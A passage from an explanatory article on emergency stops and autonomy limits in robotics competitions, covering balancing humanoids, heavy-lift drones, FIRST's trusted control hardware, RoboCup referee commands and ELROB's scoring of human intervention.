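In the simplified model behind this formula, with *z* and *Δ* constant, the point moves at a speed of

d*ξ*/d*t* = √(*g*/*z*) (*ξ* − *p*),

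where *p* is the centre of pressure, the point at which the ground in effect pushes up on the feet. If *ξ* is ahead of *p*, it moves further ahead, and faster as the gap grows. For a centre of mass one metre high, the gap doubles about every 0.22 seconds if *p* stays still. To recover, the robot has to shift *p* past *ξ* by pressing on the front or back of its feet, which takes motor power. But *p* cannot leave the area that the feet span. Once *ξ* is outside that area, the robot has to take a step or hold on to something.

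WPI-CMU's software therefore acted while *ξ* was still well inside this area. It cancelled the planned movements and froze the robot in its current pose, but kept the balance controller running, so this was a category 2 stop. On the second day of the finals, the robot's right forearm failed as it began to cut a wall with a drill. The drill wedged in the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, which gave the operators time to move it back to a stable position. According to Atkeson and colleagues, the system prevented two falls at the finals.

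This is one team's account of its own robot, but IHMC, the team whose Atlas finished second on the final day, used a similar method. Its operators heard a beep when the capture point was about two centimetres off, and the software stopped the arms at four centimetres. IHMC found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when its operators were less afraid of a fall. It said the automatic stop reduced their need to check every movement, though the robot still fell twice on the first day.

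The freeze also depended on how WPI-CMU's robot walked. Each step took about four seconds, and the team chose this slow pace partly so they could pause the robot at any point. A running robot has both feet off the ground for part of each stride and can't freeze at that moment. It needs a stop that lets it finish the stride and perhaps take a few more steps.

Keeping the power on can also be dangerous. Members of WPI-CMU could not touch their robot without two emergency stops and rubber gloves, because of the risk of a 480-volt shock. A robot that is frozen and balancing may be safe for operators in another room but unsafe for someone who comes to repair it. The balance controller also has to keep working, so if it is learned, a category 2 stop depends on a learned program.

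Agility Robotics, an American company that sells a humanoid called Digit to warehouses and factories, chose a category 1 stop for it. In an emergency stop, Digit keeps motor power until it can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* adds that Digit does the same when it loses communication. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby and has kept its robots behind physical barriers.

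Its new model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. According to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down when it detects people nearby. A seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall if it loses power. But it has to detect the person early enough to sit down, and the demonstration so far is a promotional video.

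Standards for such machines are still being drafted. According to a proposal for a new ISO standard listed by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for factory robots and driverless trucks do not cover the hazards of robots that balance. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting its members on it. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a RoboCup match even after publication.

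### Drones and the Lift Challenge

A drone in flight is even harder to stop safely, because a category 0 stop cuts its power and makes it fall. Hovering would be a category 2 stop, but it can last only until the battery runs out. Landing and then switching off the motors is a category 1 stop, which requires a working flight controller and somewhere to land.

For a small racing drone, falling may still be the best option. Pilots commonly set these drones to switch off their motors when the radio signal disappears. The drone usually weighs less than a kilogram, so if it falls inside a closed course, it may damage only itself. If it kept flying without a pilot, it could leave the course at high speed and reach the spectators.

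The drones in DARPA's Lift Challenge, scheduled for August 2026, are much more dangerous to drop. An aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) must carry at least 110 pounds (50 kg) of iron gym plates around a course at a height of about 250 feet (76 metres). If an aircraft near the weight limit lost all power while carrying the minimum load, about 75 kg would hit the ground four seconds later at roughly 39 metres a second (86 miles an hour), ignoring air resistance. The rules allow 30 minutes to fly five nautical miles, so the aircraft must average at least five metres a second, and at that speed it would travel about 20 metres forward as it fell.

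DARPA's *Information for Competitors* divides the airspace into coloured zones. Each team has a lane 100 feet (30 metres) wide, with a green zone 60 feet wide down the middle. The rest of the lane is yellow, and a pilot whose aircraft drifts into it gets a warning on a display but no penalty. The red zone is just outside the lane. If the aircraft enters it, the scoring attempt ends, and the pilot must fly the aircraft back into the lane and return to the start. The black zone begins at the geofence, the digital boundary around the whole site.

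An aircraft that crosses into the black zone triggers an emergency procedure. The pilot must first try to steer it back inside the boundary. If it does not respond, the pilot must land it immediately, wherever it is. If the pilot can't land it and it is still flying away from the site, the pilot must use the kill switch, which shuts the aircraft down. By then the pilot can't control where it comes down, but the switch keeps it from travelling further. Using the switch while the pilot can still steer or land the aircraft would cause an avoidable crash.

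The switch itself is a weak point in the procedure. DARPA's safety rule allows either a "hard" or a "soft" kill switch, and its guidance for teams refers to hardware and software versions. A pilot needs the switch most when the aircraft has stopped responding to other commands, and a software switch that depends on the same flight computer or radio link as those commands may fail too.

### Comparing the stop with the alternative

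Stopping a robot is safe only if it is expected to cause less harm than letting the robot continue, counting harm both while it stops and afterward. The designer should also compare stopping with other responses, such as landing or sitting down. The same stop can be safer than continuing in one situation but not in another.

On the second day of the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, WPI-CMU's robot lost contact with its operators for at least six minutes while standing in front of some stairs. The main effect was a delay. Atkeson and colleagues understood that CHIMP, a robot from another Carnegie Mellon team, lost contact while driving a car and crashed it. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that the car hit a barricade, which forced an emergency shutdown. Atkeson and colleagues argue that CHIMP could easily have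 stopped the car by itself. Freezing in place worked for WPI-CMU's robot, but it would have been the wrong way to stop the car, because a robot that freezes with its foot on the accelerator keeps driving.

Designers sometimes do not know of a good way to stop a robot. MIT and WPI-CMU both switched off their Atlas robots' automatic fall recovery for getting out of the car because the task was so awkward. MIT could not find reliable recovery movements with the robot half in and half out of the vehicle. WPI-CMU would have relied on its operators to intervene.

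In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for industrial engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define approved exit states for an autonomous robot before anyone withdraws its permission to act. If the robot has several, someone or something must also judge which one fits the situation. In the Lift Challenge, a pilot who keeps the aircraft in sight makes that judgment. A robot in a cave would have to judge for itself, using sensors and software that may be part of the fault.

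Team Caltech avoided most of this difficulty by letting the computer attempt a controlled stop and applying the brake mechanically if the computer failed. For a truck, full braking is nearly always better than driving on uncontrolled. Humanoids and drones have no last resort that reliable, so organisers and manufacturers also try to limit the damage when one falls or hits something. Agility Robotics used barriers, and DARPA's Triage Challenge requires propeller guards on drones heavier than 300 grams that enter a building.

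## Control hardware that teams may not change

An emergency stop is of little use if the robot's own program can cancel it. In the Subterranean Challenge, a team's software could have cancelled a stop with one short command, and only a rule prevented this. FIRST relies less on teams following the rules, because every robot has a trusted layer between the team's program and the motors, made up of hardware and software that the team may not alter. This idea dates back to at least 2017, when *2017 Control System Hardware* (2017), a guide for teams, described the roboRIO controller as running "trusted elements for control and safety" as well as the team's own code.

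The game changes every year, but FIRST expects to keep the rules on control hardware largely unchanged and marks them as such in its manual. It seldom explains these rules, though most make sense as ways to prevent a particular method of bypassing a stop.

### From the laptop to the motors

A driver's command starts at the operator console, which consists of the team's laptop and attached joysticks. The team chooses the laptop and may write its own dashboard, a program that displays camera pictures and sensor readings. But under rule R901, only the official Driver Station software may send the robot commands to enable or disable it, or to set it to autonomous or driver-controlled mode. Without this rule, a team could write software that kept sending "enabled" after the field had signaled a stop.

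Every signal to the robot must start at the console and travel over the field's network (R706). The robot carries one approved radio, which holds an encryption key for that team at that event (R702), and R707 prohibits nearly all other wireless links to or within the robot. A second radio would let someone drive the robot over a link that the field could not cut. The encryption key guards against commands from outsiders or rival teams.

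R704 limits each team to 7 megabits of data a second on the current radio. Control and status messages need only about 0.1 megabits a second, so the limit restricts almost nothing but video and other extras, which might otherwise crowd out the commands.

On the robot, the radio passes the commands to the roboRIO, the only main controller that FIRST permits (R701). A controller designed by the team might ignore a disable command because of a bug or because the team intended it to. The roboRIO sends signals to the motor controllers in one of two ways. The older is pulse-width modulation (PWM), which uses a separate wire to send pulses to each motor controller. The length of the pulses sets the motor's speed. R712 requires each of these wires to start at the roboRIO and prohibits control signals from any other source, so a second computer can't keep a motor running after the roboRIO stops sending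 signals.

Teams may also run PWM wires through the roboRIO's expansion port. R713 allows any plain wires and connectors there, but only seven approved circuit boards with active electronics. Unlike a wire, which can only pass on the signal it receives, an active board could generate its own pulses.

The other way is the CAN bus, which also carries the run signal. The devices share one cable, so one could block or alter a message meant for another, and R716 bans any device that does. R714 requires every motor controller on the bus to take its enable and disable commands from the roboRIO, and R715 extends this requirement to the modules that control compressed-air valves. R714 also forbids connecting a motor controller to both PWM and CAN, because it could then receive conflicting commands.

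These rules would achieve little if teams could modify the parts, so R710 forbids drilling, rewiring, dismantling or even painting the listed devices, which include the Driver Station software. Teams may install the manufacturer's firmware and make repairs that leave a device's performance unchanged. R625 forbids powering a motor directly from the battery, which a team could otherwise do while obeying all the rules on signals. R711 forbids connecting motor outputs or battery power to the roboRIO, except at its power input, presumably because they could damage the part on which the rest depends.

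Two more rules protect people standing next to the robot. The main circuit breaker, which cuts all battery power, must be quick and safe to reach from outside the robot, not behind a panel or beside moving parts. Each robot also needs a signal light wired to the controller. According to WPILib's *Hardware Component Overview*, the light flashes while the robot is enabled and stays solid while it is disabled.

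This protection is only partly technical. WPILib requires any CAN device that drives a motor to verify that the robot is enabled and that its commands come from the main controller. It also publishes the complete layout of the 64-bit heartbeat message. Match data, the date and time, and status flags fill the message, leaving no room for a cryptographic signature. In principle, a second computer on the bus could send counterfeit heartbeats after the real ones had stopped. Manufacturers may have added their own protections, but the basic message does not prove who sent it. To stop a determined cheat, FIRST therefore still depends on R716 and on inspectors looking at the wiring. A team would also have little to gain from cheating this way, since a robot that kept moving after a stop would be easy to notice.

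### Free code on fixed hardware

Within these restrictions, teams may program their robots as they like. They may add co-processors, extra computers that teams often use to analyse camera images, as long as the roboRIO still enables and disables every device that powers a motor. The team's program may be of any length or quality, and it may be a learned controller.

Teams also do not need a new inspection when they change their program. Rule I104 requires one after most modifications to a robot, but it exempts "revision of robot code", along with changes such as adding cable ties or labels and fitting identical replacement parts. A team can therefore rewrite its whole autonomous program ten minutes before a match without another inspection, though it would need one before its next match if it added an arm that inspectors had not seen. The exemption does not apply if the change significantly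 affects the robot's safety, but an inspector would be unlikely to learn of such a change unless the team mentioned it or the robot misbehaved.

FIRST may have exempted code simply because volunteers could not read thousands of lines of it between matches. The trusted layer is what makes the exemption tolerable. Reduced to essentials, the output to a motor at time *t* is

*u*(*t*) = *e*(*t*) × *c*(*t*), with −1 ≤ *c*(*t*) ≤ 1,

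where *c* is what the team's code requests, from full reverse to full forward, and *e* is 1 if the robot is enabled and 0 if it is disabled. The team's code sets *c*, and the trusted layer sets *e*. When *e* is 0, the output is zero whatever the code requests. An inspector who has confirmed that the wiring and firmware are in order therefore knows something about every program the team could load, including programs that it has not written yet. Reading the code would have told the inspector about one program only.

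The roboRIO applies the same separation when its battery is weak. According to the user manual from NI (formerly National Instruments), when the supply drops below a threshold (7 volts by default), PWM signals stop and motor controllers on the CAN bus are disabled. The processor and the team's code keep running normally, so the program may still request full speed, but the motors do not respond. The PWM signals come from circuits in the controller that the team does not program, so those circuits can stop the signals without help from the team's code.

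### What the trusted layer cannot prevent

The formula also shows the arrangement's weakness, which is that the trusted layer passes on any command while *e* is 1. The code can drive the robot into a wall at full speed or swing an arm into an opponent, and the layer will not stop it because it has no information about where the robot is or who is nearby.

A person can cut a harmful movement short by disabling the robot, but can't do so instantly or prevent the movement from starting. Suppose a robot is moving at 4 metres a second, the driver needs half a second to notice a fault and disable it, and the command takes another tenth of a second to reach the motors. The robot will travel 2.4 metres before it begins to slow down, on a field about 8 metres wide.

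The fixed hardware limits power, but the limit is high. A motor's circuit breaker may be rated for at most 40 amps, which at 12 volts is 480 watts. According to WPILib, this kind of rating applies to continuous current, and brief peaks can be considerably higher. Several such motors together can easily injure someone.

Switching off the motors also doesn't release energy the robot has already stored in springs, compressed air or raised weights, all of which FIRST allows. If a motor holding up a heavy arm loses power, the arm may drop. The air tanks stay full after the robot is disabled, so every pneumatic system must have a plug that a person can open by hand to let the air out. At inspections, teams must present the robot with its battery disconnected or switched off, its springs relaxed and its air released.

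Some failures leave the robot enabled when the driver thinks they have told it to stop. A driver who lets go of the joystick expects the robot to halt, but the team's code has to turn that release into a stop command. WPILib's *Adding Safety Features to Your Robot Code* warns that an overloaded program can leave the drive motors on "long after you try to stop them". WPILib's motor timers guard against this, but teams may disable them.

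The driver can still disable the whole robot, provided the laptop is working properly. This dependence on the laptop is a more serious gap, because the official Driver Station shares it with whatever other programs the team runs. On an overloaded laptop, the Driver Station can keep sending "enabled" for some time after the driver has pressed the disable key. The network can also delay packets, and the robot treats a late packet as if it were current. In both cases the robot keeps receiving "enabled" signals that are out of date, so no watchdog reacts. Even the E-stop button on the wall has this weakness, because the field's server reaches the robots only through the laptops.

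A layer that prevented harmful motion in an enabled robot would have to predict what a command will do in the current situation and replace it if necessary, as a software shield does. It would need much more information than a layer that only decides whether the robot may move. It would also be more complicated, and so harder to trust.

### The 2027 controller

FIRST is replacing the roboRIO with a controller called Systemcore for the season that starts in January 2027. It chose Systemcore after publishing an open request for proposals (Fultz and Moore, 2023, *Future Control System RFP Released*). According to FIRST's *Introducing the Future Mobile Robot Controller!*, Raspberry Pi and the robot camera company Limelight Vision are developing the core of the system. WPILib's *New for 2027* calls the change the biggest since FIRST introduced the cRIO, the roboRIO's predecessor.

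Systemcore has a four-core processor, built-in vision software and options for adding a machine-learning accelerator. More of the robots' behaviour may therefore come from training in future seasons, so it matters more that the trusted layer works the same way for any program. WPILib's *Systemcore Introduction* explains that the main processor is separate from the chip that handles inputs and outputs. In recent test versions, the input/output chip turns off the PWM outputs when the robot is disabled or when the chip has lost contact with the main processor for a tenth of a second, so the two chips have their own run signal.

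A new Driver Station comes with the controller. WPILib's *The 2027 FIRST Driver Station* describes several changes that affect safety:

- The E-stop key has to work even when another program is in front on the screen. Each time the software starts or the laptop wakes up, a person must therefore confirm that the keyboard inputs still work.
- An E-stop given from the keyboard no longer takes a restart to undo. Holding down two keys for a second resets it.
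- The developers plan to add timestamps so that delayed packets do less harm.
- The program will run on several operating systems, but teams may connect it to the field only from Windows or, if FIRST approves one, from a dedicated device.

The timestamps could partly solve the problem of late packets, since a robot could reject permission that is too old. The quicker reset is harder to judge. Teams would lose less time to a mistaken stop, so students would have less reason to hesitate before stopping the robot, but someone at the laptop could also clear the stop while a teammate still has a hand in the mechanism. The reset presumably leaves the robot disabled until someone enables it again, in which case the added risk is small.

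Most of WPILib's software is open source, but it has kept the new program's source code closed "for safety purposes". This makes it harder for a team to build a doctored copy. It is not a complete defence, because someone has already published an unofficial description of the protocol between the field and the old Driver Station. Closing the code also means fewer outsiders can check it for mistakes.

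FIRST is also tightening the rules on wiring. R717 currently lets teams add CAN buses through one USB adapter, the CANivore. FIRST's *2027 Event & Robot Rule Preview* keeps this option for one more season to ease the transition. From 2028, every bus must start at Systemcore, and the adapter may be used only as a device on one of those buses. FIRST presents this as a matter of development and testing time, but it also means that every CAN command to a motor will have to pass through a bus that the trusted controller runs.

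The largest change is in the FIRST Tech Challenge, which starts using the new controller in the 2027–28 season. FIRST's *Control System Update* says each robot in that competition will have one Systemcore and one Motioncore, a unit that distributes power and CAN messages. FIRST will allow only one model of motor with this system, the A301. Its peak power is 30 watts, a sixteenth of the 480 watts that a 40-amp breaker allows in the larger competition. The manufacturer's software will set the final limit. In terms of the formula, the trusted layer will then control *e* and also restrict how much any value of *c* can do, so the teams' code will still be able to make a bad movement, but a much weaker one.

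### Fixing more of the robot, or less

FIRST specifies the control hardware and lets teams design the robot's body. Other organisers set different limits. The Robotics Education & Competition Foundation (RECF), which runs student contests in the United States, will accept several makers' products in 2027–28. Its Achieve programme, for example, will let teams build with VEX V5, TETRIX MAX or Robits parts. Schools can keep using the equipment they own, but officials have to understand more than one kind of robot.

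RoboCupJunior, the RoboCup competition for school students, lets teams choose most of their electronics. In its soccer games, each robot carries a small standard communication module through which the referee starts and stops play by radio. The rules also restrict the robots' other radio links to prevent interference. The module only delivers the referee's message, so the team's program still has to read it and stop the motors, as with DARPA's receiver in the Subterranean Challenge.

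RoboCup's former Standard Platform League used identical robots, for many years the small humanoid Nao, and teams supplied only the software. The league standardised the robots so that it could compare programs fairly, but it had no trusted layer like FIRST's. When a referee penalised a robot, a computer broadcast the penalty and the team's program was supposed to make the robot stand still. The Humanoid Soccer League, which absorbed the Standard Platform League, lets teams enter different models, and several buy theirs from the Chinese company Booster Robotics.

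| Competition | What the organisers fix | Can the team's program ignore a remote stop? |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST Robotics Competition | Main controller, radio, approved motor controllers, Driver Station | No, if the trusted layer works |
| IGVC | The stop must work in hardware, with parts of the team's choice | No, if the team built it correctly |
| Subterranean Challenge, tier 2 | A stop receiver | Yes |
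| RoboCupJunior Soccer | A start and stop module | Yes |
| RoboCup Standard Platform League | The whole robot | Yes |

Drone racing has also moved towards identical machines. A2RL gave every team the same drone, and the AI Grand Prix supplies one too, made by the American company Neros. Identical drones also make it easier to place the nets and spectators safely, because the organiser knows every drone's weight and top speed and can measure once how far the model travels after its motors cut out. With home-built drones, the organiser would have to repeat the measurements for each entry.

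### What standard parts cost

The most obvious drawback is less variety. Teams have no choice of main controller, so a team that invents a better one can't use it in FIRST. They can choose among approved motor controllers, though the list of approved models changes. For 2027, FIRST is dropping two old models because fewer than 0.5% of teams used each of them. Ten of the twelve in WPILib's hardware overview remain, from several makers, so teams still have a reasonable choice.

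Requiring specific control hardware makes teams dependent on one supplier. *ImPIHRRfect Supply Chains* (Pilotte, 2022) warned FIRST teams during the disruption after the pandemic that parts might arrive late or not at all. The parts seller AndyMark reported much longer waits for roboRIOs, motor controllers and 120-amp breakers. The rules did not let a team without a roboRIO use something else, and Pilotte suggested taking parts from older robots. The core parts of Systemcore will come from a single Sony factory in Wales. The software also depends on a small group, since WPILib is a volunteer project that serves thousands of teams.

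RoboCup's Standard Platform League originally used Sony's robot dog, Aibo, and had to replace it after Sony stopped production in 2006. The league chose the Nao, whose manufacturer, Aldebaran, became insolvent in 2025.

A bug in the common system can affect all six robots in a match, as the faulty radio firmware at the 2012 championship might have done, whereas a bug in a controller that a team built itself would usually affect only that team's robot. However, thousands of teams using the same system will discover rare faults that a single team would probably miss. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 times a robot plays a match, and each of 3,700 teams plays 30 matches in a season. A single team has only a 3% chance of seeing the fault that season, but it will appear about 111 times across the competition.

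Testing before the season finds fewer rare faults than a full season of matches does. According to FIRST's *2027 Control System Testing Reminder*, 50 teams took part in the first wave of Systemcore tests, and Limelight has been tracing the causes of the hardware failures they reported. The developers have also fixed a fault that caused runaway control inputs when the connection dropped, one of the worst bugs such a controller could have. If each of those 50 teams ran the equivalent of 30 matches, together they would have a 78% chance of seeing a fault that affects a robot in one of every 1,000 matches, but only a 14% chance of seeing one that is ten times rarer. The rarer fault would occur about 11 times in a full season.

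When a fault turns up in the controller or Driver Station software, FIRST can require every team to install a fix. R701 and R901 set the oldest versions that teams may use, and FIRST can raise those minimums. It cannot correct the teams' own code this way.

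## Limits on autonomous operation and on human input

FIRST's control system can block the drivers' commands as well as the team's program. It blocks the drivers during the autonomous period at the start of every match, when the robots have to act by themselves. Most rules on autonomy restrict people in this way. To find out what a robot can do alone, organisers have to keep its team from helping, so the rulebook covers where team members stand, what they touch and what they transmit. Fewer rules restrict what the robot may do while nobody is steering it. The rules on people mainly keep the contest fair, and some make a robot harder to supervise. The rules on robots do more to limit harm, but organisers find them harder to enforce.

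### FIRST: twenty seconds without drivers

The autonomous period lasts 20 seconds in the 2026 game. It lasted 15 seconds in the 2020 game, according to *MATCH Play*, a chapter of that year's FIRST manual. FIRST awards more points for some tasks when robots do them autonomously. In 2020, a ball scored in the autonomous period earned twice as many points as one scored later. In 2026, a robot earns 15 points for getting onto the lowest level of the tower by itself and 10 for doing it with a driver.

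Throughout the autonomous period, the field's network blocks all driver control. Teams also cannot load new code onto a robot while they are connected to the field, so nobody can correct a program mid-match. FIRST's rule G401 requires team members to stay in their starting areas and forbids those behind the starting line from touching anything in front of it. Rule G402 forbids team members from interacting with the robot or the operator console, "directly or indirectly".

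G402 still has a purpose when the network blocks the drivers, because the console stays connected to the robot and a team's own dashboard program can exchange data with it. A student could use the dashboard to tell the robot which way an opponent had gone. The word "indirectly" presumably also covers signals to the robot's cameras. G401 lets students point and gesture across the line, and a program that recognised hand signals could treat a gesture as a command.

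Both rules make exceptions for safety. A student may step forward to protect someone or to catch a laptop sliding off the shelf, and may always press the E-stop or the A-stop. The team may lose playing time by stopping its robot, but it never gets a penalty for breaking an autonomy rule to do so.

G403 is the only rule written for the robots' conduct in the autonomous period. A robot whose bumpers are completely across the centre line may not touch an opponent, and if it does, the opponents get 15 points. Robots have good reason to go near the line, because staff put about 360 to 408 balls around it before the match. The rule does not forbid crossing, and it does not cover collisions on the line itself. FIRST also exempts robots that comply with G403 from its usual rule against damaging the inside of an opponent's robot, presumably because two programs heading for the same balls will sometimes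 collide through no one's fault. Crossing on purpose to disrupt an opponent is a more serious offence and can bring a yellow or red card.

The field's network does not track the robots' positions, so it cannot enforce G403. Each robot estimates its own position, often from the turning of its wheels and from the 32 printed markers around the field. This estimate may be wrong, especially after a collision, and the robot may cross the line without its programmers intending it. To call a violation, a referee has to see both where the bumpers are and the contact itself, and officials do not review video afterwards.

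| FIRST's limit in 2026 | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|
| Drivers cannot steer in the autonomous period | The network |
| Teams cannot load code while connected to the field | The network |
| Robots stay disabled after the match | The network |
| People stay in their starting areas (G401) | A referee |
| People leave the robot and console alone (G402) | A referee, though the network already blocks driver control |
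| A robot across the centre line does not touch opponents (G403) | A referee |

The network therefore enforces limits on when and from whom a robot takes commands, but not the one limit on where the robot may make contact.

### RoboCup: autonomous players under a referee's commands

A RoboCup soccer robot plays the whole match without a driver, but it has to obey the referee. In an early league for Sony's robot dogs, RoboCup used a program called the GameController to put each robot into one of six states: initial, ready, set, playing, penalized and finished. Robots walked to their kick-off positions in "ready", stood still in "set" and could go for the ball in "playing". A person could also change the state with a switch on the robot, but in both cases the team's own program had to carry out the command.

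The RoboCup Small Size League uses a similar system for much faster machines. Its wheeled robots must fit inside a cylinder 18 cm wide and 15 cm high, and the stronger division plays with up to eleven on each side. Nobody may enter any information into a team's system during play, only in breaks and timeouts. The referee's decisions go out over the network as commands, two of which restrain the robots:

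- **Stop:** robots must slow to below 1.5 metres a second and keep half a metre from the ball, so that a referee can walk on and place it.
- **Halt:** no robot may move. The referee uses this command when a robot is out of control, and as a rule of thumb whenever people other than the referees enter the field.

Robots have two seconds to comply with either command. A robot moving at 3 metres a second that braked evenly to a stop over those two seconds would travel another 3 metres, a quarter of the length of the larger pitch.

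A robot that is still moving too fast two seconds after a stop command commits a foul, which automatic referee software detects. Every third foul by a team brings a yellow card, and the team must play with one robot fewer for two minutes. The team has ten seconds to drive a robot off the field before the game stops and a person takes one off. The team cannot score until the robot has gone. The league's list of events for the software to detect includes moving too fast during a stop, but not moving during a halt. The human referee must handle that more dangerous case, and must make the team remove any robot that seems to be a safety threat.

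RoboCupJunior's *superteam rules* take much the same approach to a robot that drives completely off the field. The robot gets a one-minute penalty, and its team must remove it and cannot score until it does. In both competitions, officials cannot make a robot's program follow the rules, so they take away what the team could gain from a violation and have someone pick up the robot. This is reasonable for a small robot, but it would be unsafe to pick up an 80 kg humanoid that is still walking.

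RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Overview* explains that in simulated soccer, an automated referee inside the game server enforces some of the rules. If a player is still in the wrong half when the time allowed before a kick-off runs out, the server moves it back, a power that officials at a physical match do not have over a robot.

The rules for humanoids are stricter about outside help. *RoboCup Soccer Humanoid League Laws of the Game 2023/2024* (2024), which predates the merger of the leagues, prohibits any transmission from an outside computer to a robot in play. Teams may receive data from their robots, but only over a cable to the official router. Even substitute robots must face away from the field so that they cannot pass on useful information. Each robot may have at most three buttons: an emergency stop, one to start its behaviour and one to stop it.

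Read literally, a ban on all outside transmissions also rules out a wireless stop operated by the team. Someone would have to reach the button on the robot, which may be up to two metres tall and about to fall over. B-Human's wireless emergency switch is for development and practice matches, where such a ban need not apply. An organiser could keep the contest fair and still have a remote stop by giving the transmitter to the referee, as the IGVC does.

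### An "emergency stop" that took ten seconds

The Small Size League's ban on human input made it hard for teams to respond when their software crashed. The league's older advice page, *SSL Referee Box*, told a team whose AI was stuck to signal gently to the referee and wait for play to stop, because it could take a timeout only then. In 2021 the league introduced an "emergency stop" for such cases, at first only in the stronger division, and extended it to all teams in 2023.

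In the RoboCup Small Size League, a team that asked for an emergency stop got one after ten seconds or at the next break in play, whichever came first. The team also received a yellow card and had to take a timeout at once. The league meant the rule for extreme situations, such as a software crash or robots that were badly damaging themselves. The name "emergency stop" was misleading, because a robot moving at only 1.5 metres a second can travel 15 metres in ten seconds, which is more than the length of the pitch. The referee could use the halt command for actual danger.

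For 2026 the RoboCup Small Size League renamed its "emergency stop" rule "Forced Timeout". The league's *Rules* page, which lists each year's changes, gives clarity of wording as the reason and mentions no accident or complaint. The change was still sensible, because a newcomer who saw a robot heading for someone's hand might have asked for the "emergency stop" and waited for the robot to halt.

### ELROB: help that counts against the score

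RoboCup forbids human help, whereas ELROB measures it. When a team applies, it declares one of three modes of operation for its vehicle, and the judges can correct the declaration if it does not fit:

- **Full autonomy:** once the vehicle has left the start, the operator may neither control it nor watch its data, unless the system signals a problem that it cannot handle.
- **Supervised autonomy:** the operator may watch, help the vehicle interpret what it perceives, and take control at any time.
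- **Tele-operation:** the operator may drive the vehicle throughout.

The operator cannot see part of the course from the control station. A second team member, the technical assistant, accompanies the vehicle and carries the wireless E-stop. The two may communicate only through the officials.

At ELROB, the judges time every intervention, recording the operator's and the assistant's separately. In full autonomy, the operator's interaction time includes even watching a video stream for dangers. In supervised autonomy it includes active control but not watching, and in tele-operation it equals the whole running time. ELROB penalizes the team for each use of the E-stop, and considerably more for any other intervention by the assistant.

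Interaction time is easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to how well a vehicle drives without help. If an operator intervenes for three minutes of a 30-minute run, the vehicle has driven itself for 90% of the time. That figure is the same whether the operator spent the three minutes on a slow detour or used a few seconds of them to keep the vehicle out of a ditch. A team that never intervenes gets the best figure, even if its vehicle avoided an accident only by luck.

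Penalizing supervision also gives a team in full autonomy a reason not to watch its vehicle. ELROB compensates by keeping an assistant with an E-stop near the vehicle. The assistant must use it if people or the vehicle are in imminent danger, and an official can order the assistant to use it at any time. The officials' power to order a stop is important because the deduction for each E-stop might still make an assistant hesitate in a doubtful case, as the IGVC's deduction might.

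Student contests for autonomous drones commonly have a simpler rule that no human may take part in a run except to end it or make an emergency stop. A team therefore can't rescue a bad run by steering for a few seconds and then handing control back to the program. How safe the rule is depends on whether ending a run means landing the drone or cutting its power.

### Deliberately poor communications

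In the Robotics Challenge, DARPA let people operate the robots but restricted their connection. At the 2013 trials, the connection alternated every minute between a fairly good link and one with a tenth of the capacity and a round-trip delay of about a second. At the 2015 finals, a slow link of 9,600 bits a second stayed open in both directions. A much faster link carried pictures and sensor data from the robot to its operators, but when the robot was indoors, this link opened for only a second at a time, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

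A 100-kilobyte picture would have taken about 83 seconds to send over the slow link. Indoors, the operators could therefore send a short command at any time, but might wait half a minute to see its effect. This made steering every movement by hand slow and risky, so teams had reason to give the robot larger tasks, for example by marking a valve in a picture and letting the software plan how the arm would reach and turn it.

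The degraded communications link at the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals pushed teams towards autonomy, but people still helped operate the robots. Atkeson and colleagues found that operator errors caused many of the falls and failures. The degraded link also did not make the robots' own programs better at coping alone, as CHIMP's car crash showed. In the later Subterranean Challenge, DARPA did not need to degrade the link because rock blocked the radio signals.

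### How long and how far

These rules vary two things: how long a robot acts without supervision, and the scope of what it can do in that time. Scope includes the robot's speed and force, the area it can reach and the actions open to it. A simple estimate of the expected harm is

*H* ≈ *λTh*,

where *λ* is the rate at which dangerous faults occur, *T* is the time the robot acts alone and *h* is the average harm from one fault. The estimate holds when faults are rare. Limits on duration reduce *T*, and limits on scope reduce *h*.

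Suppose that a robot driving itself goes out of control once every 1,000 seconds on average. The chance of this happening in *T* seconds is 1 − e^(−*T*/1000), or 1.5% in 15 seconds and 2.0% in 20. With six robots on the field, the chance that at least one goes out of control rises from 8.6% to 11.3%. FIRST's longer autonomous period would add about a third to the risk if the robots were otherwise the same.

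A shorter autonomous period makes faults less frequent, but it does little to prevent harm from a sudden one. At 4 metres a second, a robot can cross the length of FIRST's field in about four seconds, so it has time to hit anything on the field whether the period lasts 15 seconds or 20. A time limit is more useful against harm that builds up, such as a motor overheating while the robot pushes against a wall.

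A robot may also drive itself for much longer than it goes unsupervised. FIRST's robots drive themselves for 20 seconds, but people with stop buttons are watching and can usually react within about a second. An ELROB vehicle may drive itself for several kilometres with an assistant close by. A robot deep in a cave, however, may run for minutes with nobody able to stop it. For sudden faults, how quickly someone can notice and stop the robot matters more than the official length of the autonomous period.

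Limits on scope work even when nobody reacts. A robot's energy of motion is ½*mv*², so halving its speed removes three quarters of the energy in a collision. The Small Size League limits speed during a stop to protect people on the field. It introduced the limit in 2014 at 1 metre a second and raised it to 1.5 the next year, which allows 2.25 times as much energy. During play it also restricts how hard robots may hit one another. Two opponents with velocities **v**₁ and **v**₂ have crashed illegally if

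|(**v**₁ − **v**₂) · **n**| > 1.5 metres a second,

where **n** is a vector of length one pointing from one robot to the other. The formula counts only the speed at which they close on each other, so two fast robots that brush past side by side do not commit a foul. The faster robot normally gets the blame, but if their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres a second, both do.

A precise definition lets software identify crashes consistently, which a referee watching bumpers at FIRST's centre line cannot always do. But the software records a crash only after it has happened. The IGVC's hardware governor keeps a vehicle below 5 miles an hour whatever speed its program commands. ELROB limits drones to a cruising height of 30 metres, but a drone that lost power there would still hit the ground at about 24 metres a second, ignoring air resistance. A drone that underestimates its altitude could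 also climb past the limit unless something outside the navigation program enforces it.

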